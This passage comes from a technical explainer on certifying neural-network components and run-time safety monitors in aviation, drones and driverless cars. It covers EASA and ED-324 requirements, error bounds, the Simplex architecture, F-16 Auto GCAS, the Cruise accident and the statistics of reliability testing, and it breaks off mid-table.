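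Representativeness means that the examples occur in the same proportions as in actual use. This can conflict with completeness. If one meeting in 1,000 happens in fog, a representative set of 10,000 photographs contains only ten taken in fog, too few to show whether the network performs adequately in fog. The supplier could collect more photographs in fog and give each less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

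Statistical tests can compare the brightness of the photographs with the brightness expected on site. Backgrounds are harder to compare because nobody can list all the possible ones. MLEAP, a research project managed by EASA, tested methods for judging both properties. EASA concluded from the results that assessors have to judge completeness case by case, using several methods and usually a great deal of expert judgement.

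The supplier then divides the data into three sets. The training program uses the first to adjust the weights. Developers use the second, the validation set, to compare versions of the network. They keep the third, the test set, for the final check. If they change the network because of the test results, they may need a new test set, since they have begun to fit the network to the old one.

For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other data sets. With video, a supplier could follow this rule and still defeat its purpose, because two successive frames are separate data points but nearly the same picture. A network trained on one has in effect been trained on the other. The supplier should keep all the footage from one day, or preferably from one building site, in the same set.

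EASA expects the final check to cover ordinary photographs, sensor noise, conditions at and beyond the edge of the ODD, and inputs designed to mislead the network.

After that, the supplier freezes the weights. EASA's 2024 paper rules out networks that keep learning in service, because the network in use would no longer be the one people tested.

Developers must then move the frozen network from the training computers to a much smaller one in the vehicle. They often shrink the network by rounding its weights, for example from 32 bits to eight, which leaves only 256 possible values for each. They must show that such changes have not harmed the network, and they must repeat the tests on the final version. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the draft standard requires developers to compare the network with the original after integration, because checks on individual software or hardware components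 cannot show that the whole network still behaves as it did. The program that runs the network must also meet DO-178C.

### One miss in 1,000 images

Aviation does not normally assign software a failure rate, but EASA makes an exception for learned components. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, test results should provide a conservative estimate of how often a neural network fails. EASA acknowledges that linking test results to a failure rate is difficult and needs more research.

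The site vehicle's stop function, for example, needs a PFD of at most 0.002. Suppose the supplier tests the network on 100,000 photographs, each of a different person, and it fails to detect 100 of the people. One miss in 1,000 looks like a PFD of 0.001, half the owner's limit.

A demand on the detector is a whole encounter with a person, which can span many images. Suppose the camera takes ten images while the vehicle still has time to stop, and one detection is enough to stop it. If each image had an independent chance of 0.001 of missing the person, the chance of missing them in all ten would be 10⁻³⁰. That figure is far too low, because the person's clothes, posture and background hardly change within a second, so a detector that misses the person in one image is likely to miss them in the next. Successive images resemble redundant channels that can fail from a shared cause, and the beta-factor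 arithmetic applies to them too.

| Assumption about the misses | PFD per meeting |
|---|---|
| Independent from one image to the next | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 5 percent involve people whom the network misses in all ten images | 0.00005 |
| All involve people whom it misses in all ten images | 0.001 |
| As in the row above, but half the meetings happen at night | 0.025 |

The last row assumes that 99,000 of the test photographs show people in daylight and 1,000 show them at night, with 50 misses in each group. The network misses about one person in 2,000 by day but one in 20 at night. If the site adds a night shift and half the meetings take place after dark, the average miss rate is 0.025, more than 12 times the limit. The network is unchanged, but the test photographs no longer match the conditions at the site.

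The number of images can also be a misleading measure of the evidence. Suppose the 100,000 images come from video instead, with 100 frames of each of 1,000 people. The 100 misses might be single frames of 100 different people, in which case the vehicle would have stopped for everyone. Or they might all be of one person, whom it would have hit. The error rate per image is the same in both cases. With 95 percent confidence, the first case shows only that the PFD is below 0.003 and the second that it is below 0.0047, so neither bound meets the owner's limit.

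Even if a network had a true PFD of 0.001, the PFD of the electronics would also count toward the limit. The single-channel hardware had a PFD of 0.0015 when staff tested it every four months, so the combined PFD would be 0.0025.

EASA's suggested procedure deals with several of these problems. The applicant lists the ways the network can fail, chooses an error measure that reflects the hazard, adds a margin for unseen data and works out how later processing changes the result. In the vehicle, that processing includes the rule for combining images. Requiring three detections in a row, for example, would reduce false stops, but the vehicle would also miss more people. The applicant then looks for conditions in which errors cluster, which should reveal the night-time problem.

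### Bounds on errors with unseen data

The margin for unseen data should cover the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error rate in development and its error rate in operation. EASA asks applicants for a numerical bound on this gap and gives a formula from statistical learning theory:

gap < √((d × ln(2N ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ N)

N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of examples for which the family contains a model to match each possible set of yes-or-no labels.

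The VC dimension d of a vision network with a million weights is likely to be a million or more. With d at one million and a million training photographs, the bound is 0.83, so a network that made no mistakes in training could be wrong 83 percent of the time in service without violating it. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take about 17 trillion photographs. Even a simple model with a VC dimension of 10 would need about 177 million for the same bound at 95 percent confidence.

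A separate test set gives much better bounds, because the size of the network no longer matters. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, bounding the gap at 0.001 with 95 percent confidence requires about 1.5 million independent test examples. EASA accepts this approach but notes that applicants need a large test set.

Both kinds of bound assume that the examples are independent and come from the conditions of actual use. They also limit only the average error, so a network could satisfy a bound of 0.001 and still miss every person who crouches behind a wheelbarrow, if such people are rare enough.

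### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some designers add out-of-distribution detection, a component that warns when an image differs too much from the data the network learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains why checking the ODD is not enough, using the example of a car for the European market that reads traffic signs. A check on the car's location would reveal that the car is somewhere with Chinese signs, which are outside its ODD. It would not reveal that the network may have failed to learn a European sign that is inside the ODD, either because the sign is rare and the training data contain too few pictures of it, or because the developers chose unsuitable training settings.

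Conditions can also change after the network is trained. At night, the images look different but the correct labels stay the same, so a person should still be labelled as a person. Hodge and colleagues call this covariate shift. A blurred camera or more fog than the designers expected can have the same effect.

For a few simple measurements, such as speed and temperature, a monitor can compare each value with its permitted range. EASA considers images much harder. A detector for unfamiliar images must have a high probability of accepting familiar images and of rejecting unfamiliar ones. At ten images per second, a detector that rejects 95 percent of unfamiliar images but also 1 percent of familiar ones would stop the site vehicle needlessly about every ten seconds. Waiting for several unfamiliar images in a row would reduce the false stops but delay the stop in a real emergency.

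The 95 percent figure also depends on which unfamiliar images the testers chose. It covers only the kinds they collected, which may not include the kind that causes an accident. The network can also give a wrong answer on an image that looks familiar, so testers still need to measure the network's own errors even when the detector is good.

### Proofs for small networks

For some networks, mathematicians can prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. The best-known example is a set of 45 small experimental networks that researchers trained to replace a very large table of advice in ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible manoeuvres.

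In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University checked these networks with a program called Reluplex. Each network has 300 units that either pass a value on or output zero, so there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive units. Reluplex can rule out most of them without checking each one. The researchers proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. When they checked another property, they found an input for which a network's output contradicted the original table.

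Such a proof is possible because engineers can define "near" and "from the left" in numbers, but nobody can define all images that contain a person this way. For cameras, researchers mostly prove local properties instead, for example that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 1 percent never alters the network's answer for one particular photograph. Later tools have done this for networks with millions of weights. EASA calls formal methods promising but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations. A proof about one photograph does not cover a person in a different place, and the answer it proves to be stable may be wrong.

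### Two aviation trials

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company deliberately chose a function at level D, where the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The two agreed on a method of compliance, and the FAA approved a document recording it for several types of equipment. The network still had to meet the usual requirements for its level. The trial is evidence that a regulator and a company can agree on a method, but the paper gives no error rates, so outsiders can't judge how well the network performs.

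EASA worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company, on a system that uses a camera to guide an aircraft to a runway. Their 2020 report examined how to guarantee a neural network's performance on images it was not trained on. EASA concludes from the report that, for large networks, performance bounds based on the network's complexity are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data.

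How the right answers are obtained in these cases matters more than the size of the networks. Collins can in principle run the conventional algorithm to get the right answer for any input, so it can generate as many labelled tests as it likes. For a runway camera, someone has to collect the images and determine where the runway is in each one.

### The highest grade allowed

EASA's 2024 paper caps components trained by supervised learning at level C and those trained on unlabelled data at level D. Developers also may not lower the level of individual items inside a learned component, so they can't build it from two networks and develop each to a lower level.

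Level C covers hazardous failure conditions on a drone at SAIL V or VI but only major ones on an airliner, so a learned component could be used on the drone for functions whose failure would have more severe consequences.

The draft of ED-324 has a similar scope. Its first issue is limited to frozen networks, supervised learning and level C at most, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA. For air traffic control, which uses separate scales, the draft goes one grade higher than EASA's paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

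The standard has missed its target of June 2026. The first SAE ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft on its page for the working group, *WG-114*, now with a target of 31 December 2026. It also plans two reports for June 2027, one on use cases and one on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

EASA's own rules are not final either. It published its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present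 (EASA, 2026).

### Cars, industry and AMLAS

Other industries require much of the same evidence, but each method adds something. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for road vehicles, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It calls for carmakers to carry out a safety analysis of the data set. For the site vehicle, that would mean working out how a group of people missing from the data or a wrong label could lead to a collision, and then checking the data for that fault.

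ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety from the same year, first classifies AI technology by whether existing standards can cover it. They can cover class I. They cannot fully cover class II, but additional methods can fill the gaps, while for class III no known set of methods is enough. The report also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions in operation from AI that engineers use only during development. These distinctions help a supplier decide how to proceed, but the report gives no procedure for testing a network that is as detailed as aviation's.

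AMLAS, a method that University of York researchers published in 2021, requires a written argument at every stage, from the requirements for the learned component to its deployment. The supplier has to show that the network achieves a target, such as one miss in 1,000 images, and explain why that target is good enough for the hazard. Bezzecchi and colleagues list AMLAS among the sources that informed ED-324.

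| Method | Distinctive demand |
|---|---|
| ED-324 (draft) | Proof that the deployed network keeps the properties of the trained one, and a limit of level C |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety analysis of the data set |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | A decision on whether existing safety standards can cover the technology |
| AMLAS | A safety argument for each stage of development |

### How much credit a network should get

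Some engineers think that learned components can earn high grades in their own right. Like ordinary software, a frozen network should give the same output for the same input. Testers can run it on millions of examples, and for small networks they can add proofs. According to EUROCAE (2026), a panel from Airbus, Thales, Collins, EASA and the engineering company Anzen agreed at a symposium in April 2026 that ED-324 maintains aviation's high level of safety. A conventional program may also be worse at tasks such as recognising people, so refusing credit to the network could leave people less protected.

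The opposing view is that a network should get little credit unless something independent checks it, because its developers can't inspect the reasoning behind an answer and test results hold only for conditions like those tested. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a related objection and is concerned that the draft of ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished network. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, including the expected error, the confidence in that figure and the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input. Rushby criticised DO-178C on similar grounds, and ED-324 lacks the long service record that DO-178C's defenders can cite.

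*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an American research report from June 2026, assessed methods such as monitoring a learned component during operation. It concluded that assurance and certification methods need significant advances before such components can be used safely in critical systems.

The evidence for a higher grade is strongest for small networks with a precise specification, such as those that replace a table or an algorithm. It is much weaker for a network that detects people in camera images. The supplier can measure how often that network fails in known conditions, but has no complete definition of success and only loose bounds on the failure rate in other conditions.

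Adding a second network would help only if the two rarely fail together. EASA tells applicants to check that supposedly independent components have uncorrelated errors, and two networks trained on the same photographs may well fail to detect the same people. The supplier would do better to add a check that works on a different principle, such as a laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any solid object in its path.

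## A simple monitor around a complex function

A run-time monitor is a component that monitors another during operation and intervenes when a limit is near. The laser scanner that stops the site vehicle for any solid object is one example. With the scanner in place, the vehicle can use a neural network that is hard to inspect to recognise people, because their safety depends mainly on the scanner, which is simple enough to develop and test with ordinary methods.

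Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea, in their paper *ASTM F3269*, to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998. A high-performance controller runs the system, and a simpler, highly assured one protects the system if the first controller goes wrong. Lui Sha described this in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". ASTM's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets out a version for drones.

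### The parts and the safe set

ASTM uses the term "complex function" for anything not developed by accepted aviation methods, such as a neural network or a car component whose manufacturer won't release the source code. Four assured parts surround the complex function.

| Part | Task | Example on the site vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data before the other parts use them | Rejects a compass heading of 400 degrees |
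| Safety monitor | Detects that the system is heading for an unsafe state | Compares the distance to a pit with a limit |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source at a time | Disconnects the driving software |
| Recovery function | Carries out the backup action | Applies the brakes |

The designer sets two limits. The outer limit marks where the system stops being safe, and the protection has failed if the system crosses it. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, where the backup action begins. The system may then return inside the threshold and hand control back to the complex function, or stay safely between the two limits.

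In the Simplex design, the safe set contains the states from which the simple controller can still keep the system within its limits. A vehicle 1 m from a pit and travelling towards it at 5 m/s is already outside the safe set because its brakes can't stop it before the edge.

Both the monitor and the backup action must also work wherever the system operates. If the monitor loses its position signal under a bridge and the brakes can't hold the vehicle on ice, ASTM's rules don't allow the system to be used in either place.

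### Calculating the switching limit

ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Suppose the site vehicle approaches the pit at 5 m/s. Its position data are up to 0.2 seconds old, the monitor needs another 0.2 seconds to confirm the danger, and the switch and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. The brakes then slow the vehicle by 2.5 m/s², and its measured position may be wrong by 0.5 m. If the speed stays constant during the delay, the monitor has to act at this distance from the edge:

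5 × 0.7 + 5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) + 0.5 = 3.5 + 5.0 + 0.5 = 9.0 m

But the monitor is there in case the driving software misbehaves, and the software may be making the vehicle accelerate towards the pit. If the vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s² during the delay, it covers 3.7 m and reaches 5.7 m/s before it brakes. It then needs 6.5 m to stop, so the limit becomes 10.7 m. With a limit of 9 m, the vehicle could run 1.7 m over the edge.

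A fixed limit of 10.7 m would prevent the vehicle from tipping its load into the pit. ASTM allows the threshold to change during operation, and at 1 m/s the same calculation gives only 2.0 m. The designer also has to prevent rapid switching back and forth, for example by keeping the brakes on until the vehicle has stopped.

### How much risk the monitor removes

Suppose the complex function fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. The monitor recognises 99 percent of these failures, and it is out of order one time in 1,000. If the backup action always works, the remaining rate is:

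0.0001 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) = 0.0000011 per hour

That is about 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours, compared with 100 without the monitor. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| Monitor as described | 1.1 |
| Monitor hardware 100 times more reliable | 1.0 |
| Monitor recognises 99.9 percent of failures | 0.2 |
| Backup action fails one time in 50 | 3.1 |
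| One false activation per 1,000 hours, of which one in 1,000 causes an accident | 2.1 |

Better hardware barely helps because the monitor's main weakness is the 1 percent of failures it doesn't detect. The supplier should spend the money on better detection or a more dependable backup action.

The 99 percent figure is also the hardest to prove. Showing it with 95 percent confidence takes 299 failures, all recognised. At one failure per 10,000 hours, the supplier would need about three million hours of operation to collect them. Engineers can introduce faults deliberately instead, but the result covers only the kinds of fault they thought of. This is a good reason to monitor the vehicle's position and speed instead of looking for errors inside the driving software. A monitor that measures the distance to the pit can respond to any mistake that brings the vehicle too close, including one that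 nobody foresaw.

### Lower grades for the monitored function

Under F3269, the safety assessment determines how rigorously developers must build the protective parts. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these parts need the level of rigor that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a failure of the complex function could be catastrophic and would call for level A, the monitor, switch and backup must all reach level A. The complex function may then have no level, and its developers can update it after approval with less recertification.

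This resembles the pairing of an ASIL D element with an ungraded one in cars, but on large aircraft the partner of a level A element must still reach level C. ASTM wrote F3269 mainly for drones and acknowledged in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. An applicant therefore can't assume an authority will accept an ungraded function just because it has a monitor.

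ASTM also warns against using a monitor to make up for poor design. If the complex function in the example failed once in 100 hours, the same monitor would leave 110 dangerous failures per million hours.

### Keeping a drone inside its area

Containment, step 8 of SORA, applies the same principle to a drone's position. The operational volume is the space where the drone may fly, including room for correcting a deviation. A ground risk buffer surrounds it, and a drone that leaves the volume must come down within the buffer. The adjacent area starts at the buffer's outer edge and extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at full speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For the power-line company's drone, this distance is 9 km.

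EASA sets these requirements for drones without a tether:

| | Low robustness | Medium robustness | High robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operational volume | Less than once in 1,000 flight hours, or no probable single failure causes it | As for low | Less than once in 10,000 flight hours, or not even a remote single failure causes it |
| Leaving the ground risk buffer | No separate design requirement | No single failure may cause it, and critical software must follow a recognised standard | As for medium |
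| Evidence | A declaration, with a design appraisal and tests of how the flight ends | Supporting evidence, typically from tests, analysis or simulation | Also an EASA design verification report |

"Probable" here means likely to happen at least once in a drone's life. A "remote" failure is unlikely in any one drone's life but may happen several times across all drones of the type.

The necessary grade of containment depends on the SAIL and the people nearby. Suppose the area around the power line averages 1,000 people per square kilometre and has no large outdoor gatherings. With its medium-robustness parachute, the company flies at SAIL IV and needs only low containment. A high-robustness parachute would lower the flight to SAIL III but require medium containment. A lower SAIL permits more losses of control, so containment has to stop more stray drones.

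One way to keep a drone inside the buffer is a flight termination system, which deliberately ends the flight, for example by cutting power to the motors. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022) describes a simple version for operations up to SAIL II and calculates its credit. At SAIL II, a drone may lose control once in 100 flight hours. EASA assumes that at most about a tenth of these events would take it out of the operational volume, and it credits the termination system with a failure probability of 1 in 100:

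0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per flight hour

The drone would therefore leave the buffer less than once in 100,000 hours. The calculation is weak because EASA gives the termination system's failure probability per flight hour but uses it as a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Suppose the system failed once in 100 hours, and the operator checked it only before the first flight of each day. Over eight hours of flying, it would be out of order 4 percent of the time on average, and the drone would leave the buffer once in 25,000 hours. EASA reduces this problem by asking for a way to alert the pilot when the system is unavailable.

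The credit also depends on the termination system's independence. If someone triggers it from the ground, it needs its own radio receiver and a separate frequency band. If it triggers automatically, it can't use the positioning system that guides the drone in normal flight. It may share the drone's battery, because a drone that loses power falls before it can fly away. However, a fault such as excess voltage must not both send the drone off course and disable the termination system.

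Manufacturers must carry out at least ten activations on a test bench, ten on the assembled drone and, for all but the lightest drones, 20 in flight. In flight they may record the signal instead of cutting the motors. If any activation fails, they must analyse the cause and start again from the bench tests. Even if all 40 activations counted equally, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the system fails less than about 7 percent of the time. EASA also requires as many further activations as the system is expected to perform over its lifetime, including daily checks. Testing a system designed for 300 checks would therefore produce enough successes to support the 1 percent figure, though all would come from one drone.

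EASA received opposing comments on its draft. Azur Drones, a manufacturer, objected that no safety problem in existing operations justified the extra requirements. COIAE, a Spanish engineers' association, wanted a competent third party to verify this kind of containment. EASA simplified the method but kept the declaration because it wanted small operators to be able to use the method without a full design review.

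### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force has used a run-time monitor on its F-16 fighters since 2014, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. ASTM uses this kind of system as an example in F3269, with the pilot as the unassured complex function. Pilots are licensed, but they can become disoriented or lose consciousness in a tight turn.

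Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) describe how the system works in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g. It compares this path with the highest points on a digital map of the terrain ahead. If the path touches the terrain, the system starts the manoeuvre. It therefore recalculates the edge of the safe set throughout the flight.

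The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the mission second, and preventing collisions third. If a recovery might endanger the aircraft or obstruct the pilot's task, the system stays inactive, even though it will then fail to prevent some collisions.

That order reflects experience with earlier systems, which only warned the pilot. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of these systems, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react. In a dive that loses 150 m per second, allowing two seconds for this means warning the pilot 300 m higher than an automatic system would need to act. Many of those warnings would reach pilots who were about to pull up anyway. Auto GCAS can wait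 to act until the pilot could no longer avoid the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, published by AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Some of these cases are persuasive. In two reported by Popular Science, the pilots had lost consciousness and the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the pull-up.

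A count of saves doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out crashes that the system did not prevent. AFRL, one of the developers of Auto GCAS, estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The 11 or 12 saves are far too few to confirm that estimate.

### When the monitor needs the same eyes

Auto GCAS can locate the ground from a map, without having to detect it, because terrain doesn't move. Many monitors lack this advantage. A monitor that prevents a car from hitting pedestrians, for example, has to detect them. If it uses the same camera and neural network as the driving software, it will miss the same people.

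Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, describe an automated parking system whose emergency brake acts when a neural network object detector finds an obstacle within a critical distance. The brake can stop the car if the path-following software makes a mistake, but not if the detector misses a pedestrian.

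Shared causes of failure limit the credit a monitor can be given, as they do for redundant hardware. Suppose 5 percent of the complex function's dangerous failures involve people whom neither it nor the monitor can detect. The monitor then catches at most 95 percent of the failures, and the rate in the earlier example rises from 1.1 to about 5 per million hours.

Designers can respond by giving the monitor a different sensor and a simpler task, as with the laser scanner. Stopping for every object works well on a building site, where needless stops do little harm, but not for a car in traffic.

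A monitor can also check the conditions instead of looking for pedestrians. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine measurements of light, fog and other conditions with evidence about the network to estimate how reliable its detections are at that moment. A car could slow down when this estimate drops. Like out-of-distribution detection, this method can show that the network is working in difficult conditions, but it can't detect a pedestrian whom the network has missed on a clear day.

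### When no backup action is safe

The site vehicle can nearly always stop safely, but a fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. A flight termination system deliberately destroys the drone, which protects people outside the buffer but puts anyone inside it at some risk.

When several backup actions are available, ASTM requires a rule for choosing between them, and suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk. The monitor then has to do more than detect that something is wrong. An accident involving a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, shows how much can depend on which action is chosen.

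On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

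Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and to stay where they were after others. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the accident for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, which made the car pull over. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

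The car had detected the collision, and its brakes and steering worked. The manoeuvre that was supposed to make the situation safer caused the second set of injuries. An independent monitor that only checked for a collision would not have helped if it had triggered the same manoeuvre.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the state's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not told it about the dragging. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown officials the full video. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they responded after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the accident to federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

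A simpler rule would have kept the car still after any collision until a person had checked around and underneath it. The car would not have had to work out which side was hit. The rule would sometimes leave a car blocking an ambulance or stopped in fast traffic, so a company using it would also have to restrict where its cars drive or get help to them quickly.

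## What testing and operating experience can show

Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The most direct way to check such an estimate is to count collisions as the fleet drives, but rare events take a lot of driving to measure. To show that the collision happens less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one.

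### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). For 95 percent confidence, that chance has to be at most 5 percent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3 ÷ λ

This calculation is the same as the one for the 30 parachute activations, but it uses hours instead of trials. The 95 percent has the same limited meaning, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains.

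| Failure rate to show | Hours without a failure | Time for one system running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Running 1,000 copies at once would shorten the last test to 342 years. A single failure would lengthen the test, because the 3 in the formula would become 4.7.

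A system that only just meets its target will almost certainly fail such a test. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a system needs a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the rate the test is meant to show.

### The 1993 arguments

Two papers published in 1993 addressed whether anything could replace those 342,000 years of testing when the system depends on software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could. A manufacturer also could not avoid the problem by running two separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown that such programs may not fail independently. Showing by experiment that the pair fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing.

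Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for T hours without a failure has only about a one-half chance of surviving another T hours. For a 99 percent chance of surviving the next ten hours, it must already have run for 990 hours without a failure. Adding other evidence, such as a good development process or experience with similar products, raised the level of dependability that anyone could demonstrate, but not by nearly enough.

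One reply is that airliners already fly with such software and have a good record, but that record accumulates slowly. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, they need 200 years to reach three billion hours, with passengers on board throughout. Rushby took up a better reply, that careful development is evidence that a program has no dangerous faults at all. This argument requires a probability that the program is free of such faults, and DO-178C does not supply one.

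Designers can also require less reliability from the complex software. Showing that a monitor works 999 times in 1,000 takes only about 3,000 successful trials. The 1993 arguments are therefore a good reason to use several modest protective measures, if someone can justify treating them as independent. Those arguments show that tests cannot prove in advance that software is reliable enough for an airliner, not that software cannot be that reliable.

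### Flying hours as approval evidence for drones

Testing is practical for less demanding targets. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) lets a drone manufacturer show much of a design's reliability by flying it. The required flight hours follow from the formula, since each step up in SAIL permits a tenth as many losses of control.

| SAIL | Permitted losses of control | Flight hours without one |
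|---|---|---|
| I | 1 per 10 hours | 30 |
| II | 1 per 100 hours | 300 |
| III | 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| IV | 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 (Britain only) |

EASA does not consider the method feasible at SAIL IV or above. The British version, UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, allows it at SAIL IV. The power-line company, which flies at SAIL IV with its medium-robustness parachute, would need more than ten years to reach 30,000 hours if it flew one drone eight hours a day. Ten drones could do it in about a year.

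EASA's *Comment Response Document* records objections even to 3,000 hours. Poland's aviation authority calculated that the flights would take 375 days at eight hours a day and asked for shorter tests, but EASA refused. Italy's authority doubted that the method was any less work than a conventional assessment. EASA noted that the rules allow manufacturers to replace some flights with ground or laboratory tests that give at least the same confidence, and to count suitable flights from operations at a lower SAIL.

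The manufacturer must freeze the drone's configuration before the tests begin, and later changes may invalidate hours already flown. Suppose a drone loses control after 2,000 test hours because a connector works loose. The manufacturer must find the cause and agree on a remedy with EASA. If the remedy includes a design change that might invalidate the earlier hours, the manufacturer must show through additional tests that they still count. The test programme then resumes where it stopped, although in extreme cases the manufacturer must restart it.

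This is more lenient than the formula, which requires about 4,700 hours instead of 3,000 to show a rate of one in 1,000 when there has been one failure. EASA's approach makes sense if the new connector removes the fault completely and adds no other. If the diagnosis is wrong, the drone gets credit for 2,000 hours that ended in a failure.

The flights also have to resemble the intended operation, including its limits of weather, speed and range. EASA wants the tests to allow for operators who use pilots with limited experience. An operator who relies on the results must follow the same procedures, training and maintenance instructions. At least three aircraft must share the flying, but spreading the hours can leave wear undetected. If ten drones fly 300 hours each, for example, the tests will miss a motor bearing that wears out after 500 hours. The manufacturer therefore has to limit the life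 of such parts to the hours flown by the longest-flown test drone.

The flights only partly cover the requirements for equipment and systems, so the manufacturer needs other evidence for matters such as software development. A parachute also needs its own reliability tests. The UK CAA warns that hours of operation may not allow an accurate analysis of software, and asks for methods such as test coverage and model checking instead.

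An operator can also earn a higher SAIL through routine operations. In EASA's example, an operator starts at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, the authority may let it fly at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, with everything else unchanged. The operator must show that the denser area adds no new hazards, or that it has addressed them.

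### How many miles a driverless car needs

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same formula to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The death rate in American traffic was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would require data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

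Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those in police records for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95 percent interval for the reduction |
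|---|---|---|---|---|
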